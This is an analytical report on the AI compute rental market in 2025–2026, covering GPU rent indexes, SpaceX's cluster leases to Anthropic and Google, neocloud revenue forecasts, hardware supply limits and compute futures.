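The composite index was almost the same in November 2026 as in October 2025, although one-year contract prices had risen sharply and on-demand chips had sold out. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* suggests why. The index combines prices from many sellers and gives hyperscalers more weight than neoclouds and marketplaces. It rejects implausibly large jumps, and when a seller's price is missing, it uses the last accepted price for a limited time. These rules prevent errors from moving the index, but they can also delay or hide a real change.

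News reports disagree on how much GPU rents rose in the Ornn data that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz published in October. *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026) reported that rents since January had risen 54% for the H100 and 143% for the H200. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* gave 35% and 160%. It also reported that rents were 9% to 143% above the level that steady depreciation would predict, while the Russian article gave the same two numbers as the smallest and largest rises since January. The two measures have probably been confused in at least one of the articles. In both, H200 rents more than doubled and H100 rents rose by at least a third.

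The price of compute depends more on the choice of chip than it did a year ago, so a single H100 price no longer describes the whole market. In August 2025 the H100 and the GB200 cost the same per H100e. By late 2026 the H200 rented for more than twice as much as the H100, although the two have the same peak speed and differ mainly in memory. The H200's extra memory helps in serving large models, which may explain part of the price difference.

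Prices can also stay flat while chips run out. Most sellers of on-demand compute set a fixed price and change it only occasionally, so rising demand reduces the number of available chips before it raises the price. Once a seller runs out, new customers can't buy at its posted price. Sellers can also ask for longer contracts, larger prepayments or later start dates without changing the hourly rate.

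Shanghai Metals Market's *H200 near-spot leased at 127,000, H100 five-year closed listing at 82,000* reported on 16 October that its composite price was unchanged from the day before and 6.8% lower than two days earlier. Yet customers in the Chinese market had leased 384 H200 servers, or about 3,000 chips, within about a week. The 128 servers with a published price went for 127,000 yuan each per month, or about $3.30 per chip-hour including tax. That is about half of what Ornn recorded for H200s in late November, so rental prices also differ a good deal between countries.

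Short-term prices may have started to ease. In late November SpaceX cut its price for small Blackwell clusters from $15.00–$15.50 an hour to $10–$12. CafeF's *Cơn khát GPU AI có dấu hiệu hạ nhiệt* (2026) reported that analysts at New Street Research saw the cut as bringing small customers' prices closer to what Anthropic and Google already paid, not as a collapse. The article also reported that new American export restrictions had left spare capacity in some Asian markets. Elon Musk said that prices were falling for blocks of fewer than about 5,000 chips but still rising for large clusters with fast links, though he was trying to rent out both. Even after the cut, SpaceX's price is about $4 to $5 per H100e-hour, at least three times what customers on three-year contracts paid in August 2025.

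### The largest block on offer

The largest block that a new customer could reportedly rent in late 2026 was a SpaceX cluster of about 50,000 H200s. Anthropic was using it and reportedly would not renew the lease, though neither company has confirmed this. SpaceX was offering the chips from early 2027 for about $5 an hour each, or $2.2 billion for a full year. The cluster is equivalent to about 50,000 H100e and needs about 73 MW of IT power, about the same as one of the long-term blocks that labs routinely reserve. SpaceX may also split it between several customers.

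This block isn't part of the uncommitted pool, because a new customer would have to wait months for it. The largest documented batch available within weeks was much smaller, at 256 servers holding about 2,000 H200s. It was part of the Chinese supply in October and was gone within about a week. SpaceX's short-term Blackwell offers may go up to a few thousand chips (around 10,000 H100e).

Anyone who needs more than that quickly has to combine offers from several sellers or take over a current customer's contract. A combined fleet can serve users or run many small experiments, but its chips are in different data centres, so they can't easily work together on one large training run.

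### The three measures in 2025 and 2026

Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, and it suggested that the stock would grow two- to threefold in 2026. That implies 24 million to 48 million H100e running at the end of 2026. Epoch AI's database of data centres, which covers 15.7 GW of IT power, gives a similar result. If that is 46% of the world's total, the share Epoch AI estimates for compute, the world would have 31 million to 41 million H100e, depending on whether average efficiency matches that of OpenAI's 2025 fleet or the GB200.

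If the rented pool grew at the same rate, it would now have 9 million to 30 million H100e. OpenAI and Anthropic alone probably rent 8.5 million to 11 million by the end of 2026, so the pool is unlikely to be smaller than 10 million. Other customers would then have 1.5 million to about 21 million, too wide a range to show whether they have more compute than a year ago.

The uncommitted pool is the hardest to estimate because sellers don't publish how many chips are free. The estimate for the end of 2025 is an assumed 1% to 5% of the rented pool. For late 2026, the upper figure is an assumed 1% of the largest plausible pool, and the lower figure is the total of a few offers of the size reported in China and at SpaceX.

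All figures in the table are in millions of H100e.

| Measure | End of 2025 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Rest of world, outside OpenAI's fleet | 10.3–14.3 (calculated from Epoch AI's estimates) | 17–42 (author's estimate) |
| Rented pool | 4.5–10 (author's estimate) | 10–30 (author's estimate) |
| Rented pool without OpenAI's and Anthropic's contracts | 1.6–7.1 (author's estimate) | 1.5–21 (author's estimate) |
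| Uncommitted pool | 0.05–0.5 (author's guess) | 0.01–0.3 (author's guess) |

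## Do labs' own clusters ever come up for rent?

Labs sometimes rent out clusters they built for themselves, but small customers have received very little of that compute. The main example is SpaceX, which built two campuses in Memphis to train its Grok models and has since leased out probably half or more of their capacity, almost all of it to Anthropic and Google.

### SpaceX's leases

SpaceX could rent out Colossus 1 because it was moving its training work to the newer Colossus 2, according to The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month*. Anthropic announced on 6 May 2026 that it would take all of Colossus 1, and Google signed a lease a month later. At full price the two deals would bring in about $26 billion a year, which Fortune (2026) noted was more than SpaceX's 2025 revenue.

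| Customer | Chips | Price per month | Period | Earliest exit | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, June terms | about 325,000 at both campuses | $1.25 billion | to May 2029 | November 2026 | company filing |
| Anthropic, October terms | not disclosed | about $3.1 billion from December 2026 | into 2029 | April to June 2027 | company filing |
| Google | about 110,000 | $920 million | October 2026 to June 2029 | April 2027 | company filing |
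| Reflection AI | not disclosed | $150 million | July 2026 to 2029 | not reported | press reports |
| Cursor | not disclosed | not disclosed | from April 2026 | SpaceX bought the company in August | company filing |

Press accounts of Anthropic's lease differ partly because the terms changed twice. SpaceX's original prospectus, which Willison (2026) quoted on 20 May, said either side could leave on 90 days' notice and mentioned no minimum period. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated 3 June, added an initial period of three months. Anthropic's prospectus in October described two agreements, which neither side can cancel until January and March 2027 respectively.

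*Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (Infobae, 2026) puts the earliest exits at the end of April and the end of June, about a month later than *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) does. Anthropic gave only the months, so either calculation may be right.

Some accounts also get the price wrong. Heffernan gave $1.25 billion a month as the rent for Colossus 1 alone. SpaceX's June filing shows that the rent covered about 325,000 chips across both campuses, or about $5.30 per chip-hour. Dividing it by Colossus 1's 220,000 chips gives $7.80, nearly 50% more.

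Musk's list of the chips at Colossus 1 adds up to 230,000, which leaves about 95,000 for Anthropic at Colossus 2. If those are GB200s, the type Anthropic said it was adding there, the June lease covered about 516,000 H100e at roughly $3.30 per H100e-hour. That would also raise the minimum for Anthropic's fleet in mid-2026 from 1.67 million H100e to about 1.9 million.

Anthropic's monthly rent to SpaceX is due to be $1.85 billion higher in December than in June. Neither company has disclosed how many more chips this covers. At the price Google pays per chip, it would cover about 220,000, or 560,000 H100e. SpaceX has been installing GB300s in batches of 220,000, so Anthropic may have rented one more batch. If so, it will be renting about 1.1 million H100e from SpaceX by the end of the year, nearly as much computing capacity as its entire fleet had a year earlier.

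SpaceX's accounts give an independent check on the rent. One unnamed customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic, provided 34.5% of SpaceX's third-quarter revenue, or about $5.03 billion. Anthropic reported spending $5 billion on short-term compute in the same three months. These may be the same money, in which case nearly all of Anthropic's short-term compute came from one rival's campuses, and Anthropic rented much less of the cloud companies' leftover capacity than its total spending suggests.

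Google's terms are simpler. *SpaceX, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) takes them from a filing of 5 June, the day the two companies signed. SpaceX had to deliver the chips by 30 September. If it was more than a month late, Google could leave or accept fewer chips for a proportionally lower fee. After 31 December, either side can give 90 days' notice to end the deal. Google pays about $4.50 per H100e-hour, over a third more than Anthropic paid under its June terms, probably in part because Colossus 1 is mostly older chips.

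Reflection AI, a start-up developing open-weight models, is the only smaller outside customer known to have signed a large, long lease with SpaceX. Its contract for GB300s at Colossus 2 is worth about $6.3 billion to 2029, at $150 million a month. At Google's price per chip, that would pay for about 18,000 chips, or 45,000 H100e. Khaleej Times' *SpaceX quarterly revenue jumps, beats estimates as AI business surges* (2026) confirmed that Reflection is a source of SpaceX's compute revenue, but the monthly price comes only from press reports.

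Heffernan also listed a fourth, unnamed customer, due to start paying about $1.11 billion a month on 1 December. This is probably Anthropic again. Six months at that rate comes to $6.7 billion, the value of the six-month contracts that SpaceX said it signed in July. The six months could be a three-month minimum period followed by three months' notice, and a minimum period starting in December would end at about the time Anthropic's second agreement can first be cancelled. Neither company has confirmed this, but adding the fourth lease to Anthropic's $3.1 billion would probably count the same chips twice.

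In April, SpaceX agreed to supply Cursor with compute in a deal that, unlike an ordinary lease, gave SpaceX the option to buy Cursor for $60 billion. SpaceX would have owed Cursor $10 billion in fees if it had decided not to buy. It completed the purchase in August, according to The Business Times' *SpaceX profit beats estimates on 161% revenue jump*, so any SpaceX chips Cursor was using are no longer supplied to an outside customer.

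By these estimates, SpaceX will be leasing out about 1.4 million H100e once it has delivered everything. Epoch AI's late-November estimates for the two campuses add up to about 1.75 million, which would leave SpaceX with a fifth. If Colossus 2 instead reaches the 990,000 chips Musk promised, the total would be about 2.8 million and SpaceX would keep half. In the first case, SpaceXAI would have a smaller fleet than it had at the end of 2025, although it owns one of the two largest campuses in the world.

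### The Abilene expansion

OpenAI had planned to expand its Abilene campus beyond the eight buildings that Oracle was filling for it, but it declined the extra space before any chips were installed there. Microsoft then took the space.

A start-up looking for a few hundred chips could not have used the site, because it was only space for a future data centre, and a tenant at that stage has to commit to years of rent and find the chips. Microsoft may eventually rent some of the compute to its cloud customers. These include OpenAI, which has promised to buy $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, so OpenAI could end up using some of the capacity it turned down.

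### Google as supplier and rival

Google has rented out its own chips for years, on a much larger scale than SpaceX. Its frontier lab, DeepMind, also needs those chips, so each TPU that Google rents to Anthropic leaves one fewer for DeepMind unless Google can make or buy another.

Anthropic told investors that Google, Amazon and Microsoft might "prioritize their own compute needs", Forlini reported. Anthropic also warned that these suppliers could learn about its business from the compute it orders. All three have invested in Anthropic and buy its models, and Google may provide up to $20 billion of financing for Anthropic's infrastructure. Google therefore gains from Anthropic's growth even when Anthropic takes business from Gemini, which may be partly why Google keeps selling compute to a rival.

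The SpaceX lease suggests that Google's own supply is tight. Google described it as temporary "bridge" capacity to meet demand for Gemini Enterprise, its product for businesses, according to The Next Web's *Google will pay SpaceX $920 million a month for AI compute*. The lease covers about 0.2 GW, far less than Google is selling to Anthropic, another competitor. At the price OpenAI paid per gigawatt in 2025, Anthropic's minimum payments to Google would cover an average of about 1.1 GW until mid-2033.

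Google doesn't publish how it divides compute between DeepMind and its cloud customers, but the lease shows that it would rather pay SpaceX a high price than take the same amount of compute from its existing users, whether those are DeepMind, the search business or customers with contracts it can't break.

Companies other than Anthropic also rent some of Google's compute. About 1.1 million H100e of Google's chips were probably serving rental customers at the end of 2025. Anthropic had at most about 0.7 million H100e that did not run on Amazon's Trainium chips, and some of that was Nvidia hardware in other companies' clouds. At least 0.4 million H100e of Google's rentals therefore went to other customers, including other large AI companies such as Meta.

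### Who received the capacity

SpaceX's known leases come to about $4.2 billion a month from December. Anthropic pays 74% of that, Google 22% and Reflection 4%. If the unnamed fourth customer is a different company from these three, the share paid by companies other than Anthropic and Google rises to 24%. SpaceX's short-term offers to small customers are too small to change these shares much.

Most of this compute moved from one frontier lab to another frontier lab or a hyperscaler. These transfers don't change OpenAI's lab-to-market ratio, because the chips were already outside its fleet and still are. Anthropic's ratio rises because its fleet grows while the rest of the world's compute shrinks. With the end-of-2025 figures, taking over 516,000 H100e would have raised Anthropic's ratio from 0.08 to 0.12 without anyone installing a new chip.

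The leases increase the total amount of rented compute, because SpaceX now rents out chips it previously used itself. But newcomers can't rent chips that Anthropic is already renting, so the amount of compute still available has barely changed. SpaceX's new cloud revenue shouldn't be counted as growth in the open market, because it comes from compute that most buyers never had a chance to rent.

The leases may still have helped smaller buyers indirectly. Anthropic was short of compute all summer, and the roughly 500,000 H100e it rented from SpaceX probably exceeded the whole uncommitted pool. Without Colossus, it would have competed much harder with start-ups for ordinary cloud capacity. How much the leases lowered other buyers' prices is unknown, and H100 rents still rose sharply in 2026.

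### What the notice periods could release

Short notice periods are the best reason to expect more of this compute to reach the open market. Cape Fear Advisors estimated in June that Anthropic and Google were firmly committed to at most about $9 billion of the roughly $75 billion in rent announced. That estimate used the original wording of Anthropic's lease. With the three-month minimum, the figure is about $13 billion, close to the $14.1 billion in non-cancellable compute contracts that SpaceX reported for the end of June.

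If Anthropic and Google both gave notice as soon as they could, about 1.4 million H100e would become available between April and the end of June 2027. That is more than four times the highest estimate of today's uncommitted pool. Even a tenth of it would make a large difference to buyers who now struggle to find 64 chips.

SpaceX's offer of the 50,000 H200s that Anthropic now uses is an early sign that labs' own clusters may come up for rent. On 11 November an X account posted what it called a summary of an Anthropic meeting with analysts, according to which the SpaceX contract would not run past mid-2027. Infobae reported that neither company had confirmed this. Musk replied that SpaceX would be willing to take the capacity back but expected the opposite.

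Anthropic has good reason to keep its SpaceX leases until its own sites are ready. Cape Fear Advisors pointed out that the leases can end before the capacity meant to replace them arrives, since very little of Anthropic's conditional capacity is due before October 2027. Ending them in April would mean giving up around a million H100e while Anthropic is still turning to short-term compute to meet demand.

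SpaceX can also end the leases, and it asked for that right. Musk wrote in May that the short term "was our request, not Anthropic's" and that SpaceX might need the compute back if supply became very tight, in which case the chips would return to a frontier lab. SpaceX has also told the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American stock-market regulator, that it could easily find other customers because frontier compute is scarce. Most customers able to pay $1 billion a month are already in the table.

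The outcome therefore depends on why a lease ends. If demand for AI falls, large tenants would leave and SpaceX would have to rent to smaller customers, probably at much lower prices. If a lab leaves only because its own campus has opened, SpaceX could still lease the old chips to another lab or use them for Grok. Colossus 1's older chips are the most likely to reach smaller buyers, because labs prefer the newest hardware for their largest models.

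SpaceX's expansion could matter more than the end of any lease. Heffernan cites a plan to offer outside customers 40% of the company's first 10 GW, and Musk suggested SpaceX could approach 10 GW by the end of 2027. That share would be 4 GW, more than twice what CoreWeave has running now, though Anthropic and Google would occupy about 1.2 GW of it if they stayed. Musk's dates for Colossus 2 have slipped, but SpaceX had only 1.7 GW of computing capacity at the end of September, according to Gulf News' *SpaceX revenue soars 161% in Q3*, so even half of the planned growth would leave it with far more compute to rent out than it has today.

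## How fast is the rental market forecast to grow by 2030?

Forecasters expect neoclouds to earn eight to ten times as much in 2030 as in 2025. Depending on rental prices, that money could pay for 10 to 37 times as much compute. None of the forecasts covers the pool of uncommitted compute, which could shrink even if they all came true.

### What the forecasts count

Synergy Research Group, a market research firm, forecast in *Neoclouds Currently Growing by Over 200% per Year* (2025) that neocloud revenue would grow from just over $23 billion in 2025 to almost $180 billion in 2030. Six months later, the firm's *Neocloud Market Forecast to Approach $400B by 2031* (2026) put 2025 revenue above $25 billion and forecast growth of 58% a year. At that rate, revenue would reach about $250 billion in 2030, over a third more than in the first forecast.

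The first forecast came with a growth rate of 69% a year, but going from $23 billion in 2025 to $180 billion in 2030 takes only 51% a year. The 69% makes sense if it starts from 2024, when neoclouds probably earned about $8 billion. Applying it to the 2025 figure would give $317 billion for 2030 instead of the forecast $180 billion.

ABI Research, another market research firm, also expects neoclouds to earn $250 billion in 2030, all of it from renting out chips like Nvidia's ("GPU as a service"). It expects inference, or running finished models for users, to make up 80% of the neocloud market by then.

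Analysys Mason's *GPUaaS revenue will reach USD130 billion by 2030* (2025) counts GPU rental by all sellers, but its forecast is much lower, with revenue growing from $21 billion in 2024 to $134 billion in 2030, or 36% a year. Hyperscalers took 76% of the 2024 total, so all other sellers earned about $5 billion, less than Synergy's numbers imply for neoclouds alone. The two firms must define the market differently. Lightwave's *Neocloud revenue growth is accelerating by over 200% per year* (2025) lists OpenAI among the major neoclouds in Synergy's first forecast. If Synergy counts OpenAI's sales, some of its "neocloud revenue" comes from selling access to models rather than renting out GPUs.

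The broadest forecast, from the consultancy BCG, is $2.3 trillion in AI compute transactions in 2030. Hindustan Times' *AI compute is the new oil—and needs a new market* cites it, along with BCG's estimate that the world spent about $360 billion on AI compute in 2025. That is growth of 45% a year, but the forecast includes what companies spend on compute for their own use.

Hyperscalers' capital spending shows how much new capacity is coming, whoever ends up using it. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projected that this spending would reach $770 billion in 2026 and exceed $1 trillion in 2027. For the first quarter of 2026, Epoch AI expected $155.1 billion, close to the $156.1 billion the companies spent.

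Neoclouds state their growth plans mostly in terms of power. IREN, a neocloud that builds its own data centres, had 0.1 GW operating in September 2026, according to Benzinga's *IREN Q1 2027 Earnings Call Transcript*. It has secured more than 5 GW and has more than 35 GW in development. But its co-chief executive, Daniel Roberts, told investors that much of the 35 GW is at an early stage, that not all of it will get a grid connection, and that IREN isn't obliged to build at any particular speed. CoreWeave, with 1.7 GW running and over 4.6 GW contracted, is a better guide to the next two years. None of these figures is a forecast for 2030.

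| Forecast | What it counts | Starting figure | 2030 figure | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synergy Research Group, October 2025 | neocloud revenue | $23 billion (2025) | almost $180 billion | 51% |
| Synergy Research Group, April 2026 | neocloud revenue | $25 billion (2025) | about $250 billion (calculated) | 58% |
| ABI Research | neoclouds' GPU rental revenue | none given | $250 billion | – |
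| Analysys Mason, October 2025 | all sellers' GPU rental revenue | $21 billion (2024) | $134 billion | 36% |
| BCG | all spending on AI compute | $360 billion (2025) | $2.3 trillion | 45% |
| Epoch AI, June 2026 | hyperscalers' capital spending | $770 billion (2026) | none; over $1 trillion in 2027 | at least 30% |

Forecasts of data-centre electricity use are harder to apply because they usually include data centres without AI chips, and because power grows much more slowly than compute.

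Most of these forecasters benefit commercially from high forecasts. Research firms sell their reports to companies in the industries they cover, and neoclouds need investors to believe in growth. But so far the revenue forecasts look too low. Analysys Mason's growth rate implies about $39 billion of GPU rental worldwide in 2026. OpenAI alone planned to spend $50 billion on compute that year, and Anthropic had spent $18.8 billion by the end of September. Some of that paid for Google's and Amazon's chips, which a GPU forecast may leave out, but that can't explain the whole gap. Either the forecast is already wrong, or it excludes the labs' largest contracts. If it excludes them, 36% a year would be a better guide for outside buyers than the higher figures.

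### Taking out the labs' contracts

These forecasts count rent from OpenAI the same as rent from a university, so revenue can grow while the compute left for newcomers shrinks. Suppose a neocloud has 100 MW. It rents 90 MW to labs at $15 million per megawatt a year and 10 MW by the hour at $40 million per megawatt a year, for a total of $1.75 billion a year. It then builds another 100 MW for labs and, when the hourly customers leave, rents their 10 MW to a lab as well. Its revenue rises 71% to $3 billion, but newcomers can no longer rent anything from it.

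CoreWeave had a $66.8 billion backlog of signed contracts at the end of 2025. Subtracting the maximum commitments of OpenAI ($22.4 billion) and Meta ($14.2 billion) leaves $30.2 billion.

That remainder still includes CoreWeave's original largest customer, which accounted for 85% of the $15 billion backlog a year earlier, or about $12.8 billion. If that customer had used none of its contract since then and signed nothing new, the other customers in the remainder accounted for about $17.5 billion. Smaller customers therefore probably made up between 26% and 45% of the backlog.

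The original customer may also have been buying for a lab. SemiAnalysis notes that hyperscalers often rent compute from a neocloud and resell it to an AI lab. Both the neocloud and the hyperscaler then record revenue from the same chips, so a forecast that adds up their revenue counts those chips twice.

By September 2026 CoreWeave's backlog had doubled to $132.5 billion, but the total doesn't show how much of the growth came from customers other than OpenAI and Meta. If those two labs still made up 55%, other customers' contracts had also doubled, to about $60 billion. If the labs' share had risen to 77%, other customers' contracts were still worth about $30 billion, the same as nine months earlier. The backlog consists entirely of signed contracts, so it includes no capacity that a newcomer could rent.

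In December, OpenAI planned to spend about $750 billion on compute through 2030. If that spending grew steadily, it would reach about $280 billion in 2030 alone, more than Synergy or ABI Research expects all neoclouds together to earn that year. Most of the money won't be neocloud revenue, because OpenAI buys much of its compute from Microsoft, Oracle and Amazon, but a change in its plans could still move any forecast of the cloud market by tens of billions of dollars.

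### From revenue to compute

Revenue is the amount of compute rented multiplied by its price, so:

growth in compute = growth in revenue ÷ growth in rent per H100e

Synergy's newer forecast is for revenue to grow 9.8-fold between 2025 and 2030. If rents stay flat, compute also grows 9.8-fold. If rents instead fall 23% a year, matching the historical 30% yearly gain in computing per dollar, compute grows much faster.

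However, rents rose in 2026. By October, B200 rents were up 120% since January and H100 rents were up 35%, Asianet Newsable reported. IREN has renewed a frontier lab's H100 contract at double the original price, which doubled its revenue from those chips without adding compute.

The table starts from the $25 billion that neoclouds earned in 2025. At $1.50 per H100e-hour, that equals about 1.9 million H100e rented for the whole year.

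| Rent per H100e, 2025–2030 | Growth in compute | Growth per year | Neocloud compute in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| falls 23% every year | 37-fold | 2.1-fold | 70 million H100e |
| rises 35% in 2026, then falls 23% a year | 21-fold | 1.8-fold | 40 million H100e |
| stays at the 2025 level | 9.8-fold | 1.6-fold | 19 million H100e |

If rents had instead risen by 120% in 2026, as B200 rents did, and then fallen at the usual rate, growth would be about 13-fold. One year of high prices therefore reduces the compute that the same revenue buys by two-fifths to two-thirds.

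The amount of compute a revenue forecast implies also depends on contract length. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) collected prices per megawatt from company filings. Contracts of three to six months brought in about $40 million per megawatt a year, three-year contracts over $20 million, and five-year contracts between $9.7 million and $18.7 million. In 2030, $250 billion would rent 13 to 26 GW at the five-year prices but only 6 GW at the short-term price. Some of neoclouds' revenue growth may therefore come from customers paying more for shorter contracts, especially while labs top up their supply with short-term compute.

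### Growth of the world's stock

The rental market can't grow faster than the supply of chips for long. According to the middle of Epoch AI's estimates, the world's working AI compute tripled in 2025 to 14 million H100e and grew 2.5-fold in 2026 to 35 million.

Hyperscalers' capital spending gives a rough way to extend this. If spending keeps growing by 30% a year and each dollar continues to buy 30% more compute each year, the amount installed annually grows by 69% a year. The stock would then reach about 70 million H100e at the end of 2027, 130 million in 2028, 230 million in 2029 and 400 million in 2030. Starting from the low and high ends of Epoch AI's ranges instead gives 230 million to 610 million in 2030. By then the stock would be growing 1.7-fold a year, much more slowly than in 2025.

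This projection needs about $2.2 trillion of capital spending in 2030, and the hyperscalers' cash no longer covers it. In June, Epoch AI expected their capital spending to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026 (*The finances of AI*). Further growth depends on lenders and investors. If spending stayed at $1 trillion a year from 2027, the stock would reach only about 250 million H100e in 2030.

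Continued tripling looks very unlikely. It would mean about 2.8 billion H100e at the end of 2030. Even if every chip were as efficient as those planned for Stargate New Mexico, they would need nearly 1,000 GW of IT power. The world's AI data centres have roughly 34 GW now. The projected 400 million H100e would need about 140 GW, four times today's total.

### Memory, packaging and power

AI chips need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a very fast memory that sits next to the processor. According to Epoch AI, HBM's share of AI chips' component costs rose from 52% at the start of 2024 to 63% by May 2026. At that share, a 10% rise in HBM's price raises component costs by about 6%. SemiAnalysis estimated that contract prices for two common kinds of ordinary memory were on track in the first quarter of 2026 to reach four and five times their level a year earlier. It also reported shortages of HBM,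 flash storage, and the most advanced processor wafers from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most AI chips.

The growth projections assume that a dollar buys 30% more computing each year, which may stop being true if memory gets more expensive. With no improvement after 2026, the same capital spending would give about 210 million H100e in 2030, roughly half as much as if the 30% gains continued.

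Advanced packaging, the manufacturing step that joins a processor to its HBM, is another limit. MBI Deep Dives' *The Shape of Compute Curve* listed packaging, chips and power as causes of high rents in August 2026. There is less evidence on how much packaging capacity will grow, so it is hard to tell whether memory or packaging will limit production more.

Power may become the main limit again. In *Hot Rocks and Moving Bottlenecks* (2026), energy commentator Nieboer argues that chips are currently scarcer than electricity, but expects chip production to overtake the supply of data centres with power within about two years. A company short of power would unplug its old chips first, because new ones do more with the same electricity. Replacing H100s with GB200s, for example, would give about 75% more computing on the same power. Instead, customers are renewing contracts for old chips at higher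 prices.

His evidence also fits other explanations. Owners can't remove chips that customers have under contract, and many older buildings lack the liquid cooling that GB200s need, so an old H100 could stay in service even where power is short. His argument would be stronger if operators were leaving power unused for lack of chips. Some came close to this in early 2026, when they delayed or abandoned clusters because of server prices.

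If Nieboer is right about the timing, the effect on outsiders will depend on who has already secured power. CoreWeave and IREN together have several gigawatts that aren't running yet. A new neocloud without a site would have to join the queue for a grid connection or apply to build its own gas plant, and permits for gas plants may become harder to get in states such as Texas.

### Tokens: supply and demand

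Models process text as tokens, which are usually short words or parts of words. In an informal analysis for Epoch AI, Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla estimated that the number of tokens the world could serve was growing three- to fourfold a year, while demand appeared to be growing about tenfold. They concluded that a shortage of compute was near or had already begun, but warned that the two figures were hard to compare.

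If both rates held, the ratio of demand to supply would rise 2.5- to 3.3-fold in one year and 6- to 11-fold in two. Once spare capacity runs out, use can grow only as fast as supply. Until then, companies can use idle chips, move chips from research to serving customers, or switch to smaller models. After that, prices rise or providers limit what customers can use. The tenfold figure is therefore useful evidence of a shortage in 2026 but a poor basis for forecasting 2030.

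Another Epoch AI analysis suggests that the memory shipped through 2027 could run between 33 million and 171 million AI agents at the same time if they use frontier models, or billions if they use efficient open-weight models. The best open-weight models have been about four months behind the leading closed ones since January 2026. A start-up that can accept that delay needs far less rented compute for the same amount of work, so the token shortage may hit users of the largest models hardest.

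Sellers expect the shortage to last. Marc Boroditsky, chief revenue officer of the neocloud Nebius, told CNBC in October that prices per megawatt were still rising in the company's auctions, according to Ko's *AI 컴퓨팅 가격 예상보다 더 오른다"…네비우스, AI 투자 거품론 반박*. He expected Nebius to sell all its 2027 capacity and thought 2028 might be similar.

By late November the evidence was more mixed. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden excess of supply in the preceding weeks. Sen reported that SpaceX planned to install more next-generation chips in 2027, which increased the pressure to fill its existing short-term leases. A surplus could coexist with unmet demand because, for example, the spare chips that export restrictions left in Asia are of little use to a lab that wants 100 MW in one building. But a few months of unsold servers could matter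 more to a small buyer than any forecast for 2030.

### Compute futures

Futures prices would be the best evidence of what buyers and sellers expect future rents to be, since traders lose money when they are wrong. A compute future is a contract tied to the rent of a particular chip in a particular month. In August, CME Group (2026), the American exchange operator, announced two, for the H100 and B200, using rental indexes from the data company Silicon Data. Each contract represents a month's rent for one chip. If a start-up bought one at $2.77 an hour and the rent rose to $3.50, it would gain about $530, offsetting the increase in its bill for one chip.

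CME planned to start trading compute futures on 5 October 2026 but first needed a review by the CFTC, the American regulator of futures markets. *CFTC accused of ‘double standards’ on compute futures* (Bautzer, 2026) reported that CME's chief executive, Terry Duffy, complained about the length of the review when the prediction market Kalshi already offered a similar product. At the end of October, *CFTC weighs approach to compute derivatives as AI economy expands* (Srinivasan, 2026) reported that the CFTC had asked the public for comments and received more than 100. In early November, Newcomer's *Compute Crunch?* reported that CME had postponed the launch and still had no approval. Its competitor ICE was also waiting for approval.

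Smaller venues have begun trading. Kalshi lets customers trade on weekly and monthly chip rents, and since July Kalshi (2026) has published a curve of expected rents for the B200, H200 and A100 based on those trades. Architect, which has an exchange in Bermuda, offers compute futures. In December Compute Desk (2026) announced futures on an exchange in Cyprus, which it described as the first on an EU-regulated trading venue. Only approved professional members can trade there. Hindustan Times reported that the start-up Luxor had signed tens of millions of dollars' worth of swaps, private contracts that guarantee a server owner's income.

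None of this gives a market price for compute in 2030. Kalshi's underlying markets cover weeks and months. CME's contracts would reach at most 36 months ahead, according to Al Bayan's *بورصة شيكاغو تدرج قدرات الحوسبة في المشتقات المالية*, so even if they launched in early 2027, they would cover rents only until early 2030.

Rental contracts give a rough substitute. IREN recently signed one customer for five years at $22 million per megawatt a year and another for a shorter period at more than $40 million. If the short contract lasts six months, the first six months are worth $20 million per megawatt at the short-term price. The five-year contract costs $110 million per megawatt, which leaves $90 million for the remaining four and a half years, or $20 million a year. The two prices then imply that the rent on the same equipment will halve after the first six months.

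That is not much more than the fall expected as chips age. If new chips give buyers 30% more computing per dollar every year, rents on existing chips should average about 45% less over those later years than in the first six months. So the contracts fit a return to the usual decline in prices, without a large surplus or a lasting shortage. The comparison isn't exact, because the five-year customer prepaid about 90% of the chips' cost and probably got a discount from IREN in return.

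Traders may struggle to agree on a standard product. Al Bayan recalled that companies tried to trade internet bandwidth in 1999, but quality varied too much between suppliers, and the market collapsed along with Enron, its main backer. Compute has a similar problem, since an hour on an H100 can't replace an hour on a B200, and each chip becomes outdated within a few years. Prices also swing widely, and Al Bayan put the hourly rent of an H100 at $8 in early 2024 and less than $2 in late 2025. Large swings make hedges more useful but also riskier to sell.

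Futures and swaps would help small buyers mainly by making it easier for neoclouds to borrow. A neocloud that used them to fix its future rental income might get a loan without the hyperscaler contract or guarantee that lenders usually require, and could then rent to many small customers on short terms. David Olsen, chief investment officer of the trading firm Jump, said the market is still "a long way" from having the clearing houses that would make such hedges safe, and some people in the industry think it could take decades to mature.

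## Is the gap between one lab and the market widening or narrowing?

The gap between OpenAI and the rest of the world widened in 2025 and probably widened again in 2026, but it may not keep widening until 2030. Under its spending plans, OpenAI would end the decade with between 11% and 21% of the world's compute, compared with 11% at the end of 2025. The gap between OpenAI's compute and what a newcomer can rent within weeks is far larger and has almost certainly grown, but it could also shrink faster.

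### The ratio since 2023

The size of OpenAI's fleet is known for the end of 2023, 2024 and 2025, but Epoch AI has published an estimate of the world's running compute only for the end of 2025, 16 million H100e. The earlier totals can be calculated from two Epoch AI growth figures. The world's stock tripled in 2025, so it was about 5.3 million H100e at the end of 2024 and grew by about 10.7 million in 2025. That increase was 2.7 times the increase in 2024, so the stock grew by about 4 million in 2024, which leaves 1.4 million at the end of 2023.

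The estimate for 2026 uses a newer figure from Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, which reported in October that the computing power of chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If 2026 adds 2.5 times as much computing power as 2025 did, the world will end the year with about 43 million H100e, towards the top of the earlier estimate of 24 million to 48 million.

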